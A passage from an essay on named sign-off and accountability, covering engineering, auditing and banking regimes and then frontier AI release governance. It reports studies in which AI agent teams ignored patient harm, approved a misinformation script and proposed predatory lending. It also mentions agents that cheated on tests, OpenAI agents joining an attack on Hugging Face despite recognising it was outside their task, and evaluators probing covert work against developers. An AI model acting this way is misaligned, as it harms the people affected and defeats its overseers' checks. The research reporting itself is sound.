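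After the Hyatt Regency collapse, the engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The defence failed, and Missouri's board revoked both men's licences. A rule made beforehand about who designs the connections would have been more useful. The American Institute of Steel Construction's code of practice now has the designer choose, for each connection, whether to design it fully, have an experienced steel detailer complete it, or leave it to a licensed engineer working for the fabricator. If the designer specifies this properly, no calculation goes undone because two firms each expected the other to do it.

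### When accountability improves judgment

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability improves thinking only in some circumstances. People were most likely to think hard and criticise their own reasoning if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify themselves to a reasonably well-informed audience whose views they did not know and who had a legitimate reason to ask. This audience also cared about accuracy, and cared more about how people had reached the judgment than about the result.

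The timing of accountability matters because people who have already committed to a position tend to put the extra effort it prompts into defending that position. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence in a criminal case and usually gave too much weight to whatever came first. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who found out afterwards did not. A quality director who first thinks about explaining her approval when an inspector calls is in the same position as those who found out afterwards.

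People who must answer to an audience whose views they know are tempted to say what it wants to hear. Being judged only on results can make people anxious without showing them what to do differently. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates reported in 1996 that accountability for the process made people's confidence match their accuracy better, while accountability for the outcome did not help. When Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to predict students' grades, accountable participants paid more attention to useful facts but also to irrelevant ones, so their predictions distinguished less between students.

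In Cymek's monitoring experiments, people who knew in advance that they would get feedback on their own work checked as much as people working alone, which fits the first part of this account. Real approval regimes only partly meet the conditions.

| Regime | What the authorities judge | What usually opens an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person | Whether the batch complied and her reliance was well founded | A routine inspection or a defective batch |
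| Sarbanes-Oxley certificates | What the officer knew and whether the controls were sound | A misstatement or suspected fraud |
| Senior Managers regime | Whether the manager took reasonable steps | A breach by the firm |
| Engineer's seal | Whether the engineer supervised the work and met professional standards | A complaint or a failure |

All of them judge the process to some degree, and the signer knows in advance that she may have to answer. But only drug manufacturers expect regular inspections of the process when nothing has gone wrong. The other inquiries mostly begin after a bad result, which makes it harder to judge the process fairly. Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same medical decision as worse if the patient died. A signer who expects to be judged this way has reason to prepare a defensible file, which may not involve finding the error.

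The popular claim that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom should not count as evidence on whether sign-offs work. A 2012 article reported this effect, but the same researchers failed to replicate it in 2020, and the journal retracted the article in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data.

### Auditors who sign by name

Auditing comes closest to a natural experiment, because countries changed the rule on naming a person while the job stayed much the same. One partner at an accounting firm leads the audit of a company's books. In Britain the audit report used to need only the firm's name, but for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008 the lead partner had to sign it in their own name on behalf of the firm.

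Carcello and Li (2013) compared audits before and after the change. Afterwards, companies reported smaller abnormal accruals, the part of profit that rests on accounting estimates and that the business itself does not explain. They were less likely to narrowly meet or beat a profit target, and auditors issued qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts, more often. Profit figures became more informative to investors, and audit fees rose. All the changes were statistically significant, and the improvement in quality remained when the researchers used companies from other countries as a comparison.

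This is the best evidence that a personal signature helps, but it has gaps. Abnormal accruals are an indirect sign of a weak audit, and measuring them requires a model of normal accruals. The British rule also took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, and the crisis may have affected foreign companies differently. More qualified reports could mean that partners found more problems or that they became quicker to protect themselves. The higher fees fit either explanation, since clients might have paid for extra work or for the partner's extra risk.

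The Netherlands introduced a similar rule in 2006, but Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that it improved audits. They noted that Dutch audit quality may already have been high, which would have left little for the signature to improve.

The American rule is weaker, and so is the evidence that it works. Since 31 January 2017 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, has required firms to file the lead partner's name on a publicly searchable form, but the partner need not sign the audit report personally. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) found signs of better audits in the first year. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) used several comparison groups to account for improvements that would have happened anyway, and found little evidence that the change affected quality or fees.

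I would expect a comparison-group study to be nearer the truth than a before-and-after one, 

because company accounts change from year to year for many reasons. The partner's own firm and the regulator's inspectors also knew who he was all along, so the American form mainly told investors.

Investors have also had mixed reactions to executives' certificates. In the summer of 2002, shortly before the act, the SEC ordered the heads of the largest American companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that the stock market barely reacted. Hirtle (2006) studied only bank holding companies and found that share prices rose slightly when their heads certified the accounts, especially at banks whose finances were harder for outsiders to understand. Share prices reflect what investors believed about the accounts, so neither study shows whether executives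 read them more carefully.

### A decade of official reviews in Britain

Nobody has run a comparable test of the Senior Managers regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority's evaluation of December 2020 relied largely on surveys and interviews, and about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. The FCA (2025) reported wide support and general agreement that the regime was meeting its objectives. Firms have reasons to praise their supervisor's rule when the supervisor asks about it, and managers may sincerely feel more responsible without providing better oversight.

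The fullest recent review, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), drew on 58 consultation responses. It kept individual accountability as the aim but concluded that several of the statutory requirements added nothing further to governance or conduct. The sharpest criticism concerned certification, which requires firms to vouch each year for staff below senior level whose jobs could cause serious harm. Large firms described doing thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents thought the certificate had become a formality. A small minority defended certification because they thought it maintained individual accountability below senior level.

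The regulators have since proposed to abolish certification. The National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports an estimate that the latest reforms would save firms around £2 billion over ten years, and its *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) reports that the regulators recognise a lighter burden may bring more risk. Neither the savings nor the complaints show how much misconduct the certificates prevented.

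The small number of fines could mean that managers behave well because the duty exists, or that the duty is hard to enforce. The FCA's *Enforcement Guide* gives some support to the second explanation, because it describes cases against individuals as more strongly contested, harder to prove and slower than cases against firms. The FCA still considers cases against individuals an important deterrent.

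### Too much caution

A named person can protect herself by refusing. Suppose there is a probability p that a batch is bad. Shipping a bad batch does harm D, and withholding a good one does harm W to patients who go without. Patients are better off with the batch if

p < W / (D + W)

If releasing a bad batch does 99 times as much harm as withholding a good one, the company should release any batch whose risk of being bad is below 1%. But if the Qualified Person personally stands to lose 999 times as much from a bad release as from a needless refusal, she will release only batches whose risk is below 0.1%. She will withhold every batch with a risk between 0.1% and 1%, although patients would be better off receiving it.

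The same formula describes an approver who is too lax. If her employer punishes delays and the regulator seldom punishes errors, her penalty for a bad release might be only nine times her penalty for a refusal, and she will accept risks of up to 10%. Naming her ties the decision more closely to the penalties she faces, so it helps only if those penalties roughly match the harm to others.

Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked people to make decisions about a drug that would save some patients and kill others. Participants were more reluctant to accept deaths from a drug that was not yet on the market than from one already in use. Accountability strengthened this reluctance, and accountable participants were more inclined to postpone the decision or pass it to someone else. This tendency is a problem for named accountability because it can lead a worried approver to collect more signatures.

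Regulators can reduce the problem by protecting careful decisions that turn out badly. The FCA does not treat managers as in breach if they assessed the information with due care, reached a reasonable conclusion and acted on it. Annex 16 allows a Qualified Person to certify a batch with an unexpected deviation if the product still meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment finds the effect negligible. The company must also investigate the deviation and correct its cause. Neither rule punishes needless refusals, so some of the imbalance remains.

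### Blaming the last signer

The person whose name is on the form is also the easiest to blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) used a four-person game to show how readily blame shifts. The first player could split 20 points equally, or give nine each to himself and the second player and one each to the other two. He could also let the second player choose. The two potential losers could then pay to punish anyone. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, most of the punishment fell on the second, although the first had profited just as much and could have chosen the fair split himself.

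An organisation could use a named approver in the same way. Executives could set the deadline and budget but leave the signature to a quality director, and an inquiry that found her name might stop there. People who think of responsibility as a fixed amount would feel the matter was closed. In the TSB case, regulators fined both the bank and the chief information officer, so they did not treat him as the whole explanation, but his is the name attached to a failure that involved two companies and many employees.

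Whether the signer is a scapegoat depends partly on what she could have done. It is fair to ask her why she signed if she could stop the release, see the evidence, get the time to read it and refuse without losing her post. If she had fourteen files due by Friday and a manager who replaces people who refuse, her signature mostly protects that manager. Britain's duty of responsibility allows for this to some degree, because the FCA considers what a competent person could have done in the same position with the same responsibilities. The FCA can also examine the senior managers responsible for staffing and reporting lines, which is harder under a rule that covers only the person who signed the certificate.

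## Do AI agents that share a task neglect its safety?

In tests so far, AI agents that share a task often neglect its safety, though the effect varies widely between models and tasks. An AI agent is a language model that does a task over many steps, using tools such as a file system, without a person approving each step. When researchers gave the same job to one agent and to a team of nine, the team usually built a less safe product, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of the whole product's safety and giving the team a written account of what safety required helped most.

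This affects human sign-off chains because agents now do much of the work that approvers sign off on. *Worse Together* (2026) cites a projection that Anthropic's Claude Code alone will write over 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of the year. Some software teams have one model draft code and another inspect it, which *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compares to review between human engineers. A human approver might check such work less closely because agents have already checked it, just as students inspected circuit boards less closely when a robot seemed to have inspected them first.

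### A consultancy staffed by agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten of them the agents worked as business consultants, and the researchers based each client's request on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. For example, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans and mentioned that poorer households and some minority groups were among its most profitable customers. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target these groups and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. A team running the same model recommended finding customers in low-income areas and selling them loans to refinance every 18 months. It also suggested preparing documents to defend the policy to regulators.

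Shen and colleagues had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 1 for business value and for ethics, based on the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. They report that on the bank task, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but refusals explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters who did not know the source of each proposal also gave teams lower ethics scores (0.38 against 0.72).

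The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, did them without considering ethics. When other agents objected by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In a software task, one agent wrote a script that favoured misinformation, and the reviewing agent approved it even though its own version was more balanced. Shen and colleagues think an agent may check its own work less carefully when another agent will review it. The examples do not show how often this happens.

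The gap depended on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consultancy tasks and a hospital task, but it stayed the same size in a task about recommending news. There was no clear gap with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored low on ethics with or without a team.

### Nine agents build a sepsis classifier

Four of the same researchers then looked for the cause. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They gave the agents 400 patient records and tested the program on another 100. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and the researchers told the agents that a missed case was fatal.

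The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. Within the budget, the program could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to compromise on each.

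In the team version, a manager agent split the job into eight modules and gave each to a different coder agent. All nine agents ran the same model. The coders shared files but could not message one another. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients the program selected for treatment. The researchers compared the team's score with that of a single agent that did the whole job.

They also repeated the news task, in which agents build a program that picks 50 of 90 articles. The selected articles should attract five million views and include at most 5% misinformation, but the most popular articles are mostly misinformation. Here the safety score was the share of selected articles that were not misinformation.

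The table shows how many percentage points each team scored above or below a single agent running the same model, calculated from the researchers' estimates. They typically ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. The "safety lead" teams had one agent in charge of safety and a written safety specification.

| Claude model | Sepsis: ordinary team | Sepsis: team with safety lead and document | News: ordinary team | News: team with safety lead and document |
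|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | +25 | −3 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −7 | −17 | −1 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | +1 | −12 | −8 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | +6 | −15 | −4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +18 | −14 | −2 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will do a task by testing one agent, or by testing the same team on another task. Shen and colleagues saw an improvement with Opus 4.5 on the hospital task, but it did not continue in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two studies organised their teams differently, however.

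A higher safety score does not always mean a better program, since one that treated everyone would score 100% and cost $4,000 per patient. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard because it shows how a well-informed agent weighs safety against cost. That is a reasonable benchmark, but a hospital might prefer a different balance.

### Reviewers, shared duties and a safety lead

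Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap by having a separate agent, another coder or the manager review each coder's work. They then repeated all three arrangements with reviewers instructed to consider the safety of the whole system and reject work that endangered it. None of these arrangements reliably brought the team back to the single agent's level.

One possible reason is that writers and reviewers ran the same model. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a model may overlook the kind of fault it tends to produce. The reviewers also judged one coder's submission at a time, and a fault in how eight modules work together may not be visible in any one of them. A human approver therefore can't conclude from eight approved modules that anyone has tested the finished program.

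Opening a group chat helped some models. It recovered 54 of the 59 points Mythos Preview lost on the sepsis task and 16 of the 36 Opus 4.7 lost, but Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with the chat.

The researchers also changed who was responsible for safety. In one version, they told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, including those from other coders' modules. In another, coders had to report concerns to the manager. In a third, the manager made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, only the safety lead brought several models back to the single agent's level, and its effect was uneven on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.

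Adding a written safety specification from the manager gave the most reliable results on both software tasks, including in the worst runs. Similarly, in the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, in which naming one reader settles who will read, but there is no evidence that the agents weighed the effort of checking against the chance that another would do it. Making every agent watchful can also reduce a team's output. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four agents running GPT-5.4-mini make soup together in a video game, sometimes with one secretly instructed to disrupt the work. The others nearly always named the culprit eventually, but the team recovered only when the message naming it also explained what had gone wrong. Telling agents to identify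 whoever was causing problems helped in the hardest case, but cut output by 37.5% when no agent was misbehaving.

### Testing, discovering and fixing

Srinivasan and colleagues use "diffusion of responsibility" for behaviour in which agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. They make no claim about what the agents feel. To measure this behaviour, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of each run and record, for the sepsis task, whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it failing patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Claude had to support each "yes" with a quotation.

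Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the program less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Some agents noticed that patients were going untreated but said nothing, argued that it was acceptable, or said another agent should deal with it.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups disappears after accounting for something that happens in between. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than ordinary teams. When the researchers compared runs with the same record on testing, the difference fell to 18.4 points. Also matching runs on discovery reduced it to 16.8, and matching on attempted fixes as well reduced it to 3.9, which was no longer statistically significant. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 20.2 of the 24.1 points,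 or 84%.

They also accounted for 76% of the safety lead's improvement over the ordinary team, but only 6% of the improvement from the written specification. Teams with the specification did not test more or discover more harm. The researchers infer that it made agents more cautious within their own modules, which would explain why combining it with a safety lead worked best.

The 84% is an estimate of association, and the causal share could be smaller. The researchers randomly assigned the set-ups but could not assign the behaviours, so another factor, such as poor instructions from the manager, might have led to both less testing and a worse program. The annotating model also had access to each program's final results. It was instructed not to reason backwards from them, but it may still have been more likely to find neglect in runs that ended badly.

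In the news task, the same analysis explained only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Ordinary teams discovered harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% for sepsis, and Mythos Preview teams never did. Shen and colleagues' earlier results suggest a possible cause for the rest of the gap. Single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, whereas teams relied on the language model alone in 37 of 50. Dividing the job may have led teams to leave out the safeguards at the design stage, before anyone could have tested the program.

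### Loafing or following instructions?

A coder agent told to write one module has done its job if it writes that module well. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that staying within an assignment can be sensible, because agents that take on work nobody gave them can also cause harm. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examines the opposite failure, in which agents act on work assigned to other agents because the system lets them. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) recall a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face even though they had recognised that it was outside their task.

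The sepsis experiment can't show whether the coders were loafing, since the single agent had to build the whole program and each coder had only one module. Researchers could separate loafing from the effect of a smaller job by giving a coder the whole program and telling it that eight others were doing the same work. If it tested less than an agent that believed it was alone, its belief that others were doing the same work would be the cause.

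*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) comes closer because it kept the task the same. The experiment gave three models a logic problem with a misleading answer planted in it and told them that other models would check their work. Mentioning one checker changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and source material. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. In the other eight, accuracy fell sharply only when the prompt stated that two or more checkers had already agreed on the wrong answer. In that case, GPT-5.4's accuracy on problems placed among software reports fell from 100% to 23%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the checkers' answer.

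Shehata and Li call this loafing, but giving in to a mistaken majority is closer to conformity. The checkers existed only in the prompt, so the result may not apply to working teams. Apart from GPT-5.4's drop in one combination, the result gives little support to the idea that models try less hard just because someone else will check.

In the sepsis task, however, telling all eight coders to look after the whole system did not close the gap. If the coders were only keeping to their instructions, this should have worked about as well as telling one. The result looks more like human diffusion of responsibility, though there could be a simpler reason, such as each coder finishing its module before the complete program was ready to test.

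The two explanations lead to different remedies. If agents neglect safety because nobody assigned it to them, whoever sets up the team can assign it. If they neglect it because others share the duty, assigning it to more agents won't help.

### How far the results reach

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and Anthropic has since released newer ones. They chose software tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, and set goals that no program could meet. The results show how badly a team can do under those conditions, but not how often ordinary teams neglect safety. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that such comparisons have not established that the individual agents were fully aligned, so some of the fault may lie in the models.

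Wu and colleagues tested 18 models on eight aspects of teamwork. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a failure reflected how it worked with others. In the tests of initiative, the team needed something that was nobody's job, such as help for a struggling teammate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 87% of these tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 73% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 72%, while two open-weight models passed none. The benchmark did not vary how many agents shared the duty, so it cannot show whether a larger team makes each agent less likely to act.

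In another of their tests, which is closer to a second check, the model took over work in which a weaker model had cheated on its tests or written a false record, and had to find the problem, repair it and tell the team. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 97% of these tasks when nothing was wrong with the inherited work, but 81% when the previous model had cheated.

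## Who signs off the release of a frontier AI model?

The company that built a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, decides whether to release it. Neither California's law on such models nor the EU's requires an official to approve one before customers can use it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the others involved either advise or oversee him. Anthropic's 2025 rules gave the decision to two people, and Google DeepMind's gave it to committees. Government institutes and independent evaluators often test a model beforehand, but the company doesn't need their consent. None of the laws and agreements described below makes anyone personally liable for a release.

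### One approver at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three dangerous capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and a "Critical" threshold, for models that create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

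Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) listed the preparedness team, which measures dangerous capabilities, among the teams behind this work. The Financial Times later reported that the company had disbanded that team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

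Both reports go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. After reading the Capabilities Report, the group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper tests. After reading the Safeguards Report, it can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It makes some decisions itself, such as whether the framework applies to a borderline model.

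The group only advises on the release itself, however. The chief executive or his designee can accept or reject its recommendation, and also accepts any residual risk. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The group is in the same position as the statistician in the medicine factory, although it has much better access to the evidence.

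OpenAI's procedure has a single approver for the release, which reduces the problem of many hands. An investigator would know to start with the chief executive, unless he had designated someone else. But the framework does not require him to sign a statement about the model, as a Qualified Person must for a batch of medicine, nor does it require the company to publicly name a designee.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. They are overseers rather than approvers, because a model can be released if they do nothing, whereas it stays unreleased until an approver consents. The board could still be counterfactually responsible for a bad release if it learned of the decision in time to reverse it.

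Employees can raise concerns about breaches of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact details to protect safety or intellectual property.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

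### A second framework for legal duties

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The newer framework has a lower threshold for harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, which the older framework does not track as separate categories.

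Its short section on allocating responsibility makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. For more detail on who decides, the section refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives the decision to the chief executive or his designee. The Irish directors could therefore find themselves overseeing the risks of a model whose release someone outside their company approved.

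OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. An investigator could later compare this record with what the company knew at the time. The record would be more useful if it also included the name of the person who accepted the risk.

Thompson wanted organisations to appoint particular people to look after their procedures. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the governance framework and decides which are needed. Seven roles or groups can propose changes, including the Safety Advisory Group and the head of preparedness. The board's safety committee and the Irish board see the important changes. This arrangement should keep the framework in line with the law, but a legal department may be less likely to notice that the tests have become outdated.

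### Has OpenAI replaced its framework?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by late November 2026, but it has changed its practice considerably. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said it would take its review of the incident to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite.

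In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The pauses show that OpenAI is willing to delay its own work at considerable cost. But the announcement lists "OpenAI" as its author and does not specify who ordered the pauses or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended them.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the existing framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It also committed to halting development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework in *Path to Astra* and described stronger safeguards for it. OpenAI may have met its commitment on safeguards through its announcements, but it seems not to have revised the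 framework first, as it had expected to.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still writing a framework to require this.

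According to the newest account of the process, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. In the post, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the Preparedness Framework the group reviews every deployment in scope. Taken literally, this would make the group's review optional, though the blog post may just be loosely worded.

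Staff below the leadership can also stop some work. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The teams therefore don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop it, but all three share the duty to do so.

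### Two people at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first developer to publish a policy of this kind. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to look after the policy.

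This officer is the closest any of the three developers has come to having a named approver. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the officer and the chief executive made the final decisions on capabilities, safeguards and deployment. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously. Anthropic publicly announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take the post. If the two had to agree, each had a veto, so both would have been counterfactually responsible for a bad release. But Kaplan also helped lead the research whose results he had to approve.

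Before going ahead with a model that needed stronger safeguards, the two had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in February 2026. The July update (2026) includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports, external reviews of those reports, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complains that version 3 abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about the risks (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). An automatic stop would have limited what anyone could approve, so removing it leaves more to the judgment of whoever decides.

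The Trust gained some influence in April, when Anthropic authorised it to request external reviews of Risk Reports and made the choice of reviewers subject to its approval. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. The Trust's power over the choice of reviewers does not let it veto a release.

The published reports are unusually open about what remains uncertain. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment (behavior their developers did not intend) that it has not detected. If they did, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Somebody at Anthropic has to accept the remaining risk.

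The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may be able to spot gaps in the argument, but it is only weakly independent because Anthropic made both Claude and the models being assessed. An outside review is more informative. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the method of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Calvin, a critic, calls it weaker than the main policy and says it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If so, the gap matters because employees use models before the public does. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so a procedure that begins with public release would have come too late.

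### Committees at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the decision to groups. Under the February 2025 version, the company prepares a response plan when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review and approve the plan. The framework named three possible bodies, which were DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model has reached a dangerous level for misuse, the company can't release it generally until the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended safety-case reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

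These bodies are approvers, because the release needs their consent. By finding the safety case adequate, they also in effect accept the residual risk. But the framework does not specify which council will handle a particular release, how it votes or who chairs it. An outsider investigating a bad release would therefore find it harder than at OpenAI to identify the person to question. Britain had the same difficulty with bankers, which helped bring about its Senior Managers regime.

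The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company implements the framework. It may therefore have to judge a system it helps run. Thompson saw this conflict between independence and knowledge in his own proposal for overseers.

### What outside evaluators can vouch for

Outside evaluators usually test a few dangerous capabilities for a limited time, on terms agreed with the developer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It described their work as "an additional layer of validation for key risks" and has also said that such evaluations "supplement" its own. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commissions independent evaluations when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and the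 evaluations are "available and feasible".

The testers make modest claims. When Britain set up its institute in 2023, the government wrote that the institute's evaluations would not be comprehensive and that the aim was not to designate any system as "safe". METR, which had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, said in 2025 that testing a model's capabilities before release was not sufficient to manage the risk, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported.

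METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had provided the final model, along with a version with fewer restrictions and the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no veto over the release. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

OpenAI has since let evaluators further in. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, it announced agreements with four organisations that will work with its internal systems and staff. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

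| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
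| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees told it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so, which is useful for accountability because the public can learn of the refusal even when the underlying information stays private.

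In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. The blogger argues that the new terms fall well short, because the assessors have no access to the company's internal messaging and can speak only to some staff. He also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An outside reader can therefore learn a good deal about a model's behaviour from these assessments, but not whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the right evidence or whether leadership overruled it. Transluce may come closer to answering that in a follow-up planned for early 2027, when it should receive information on how test results affect release decisions.

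### What the law requires

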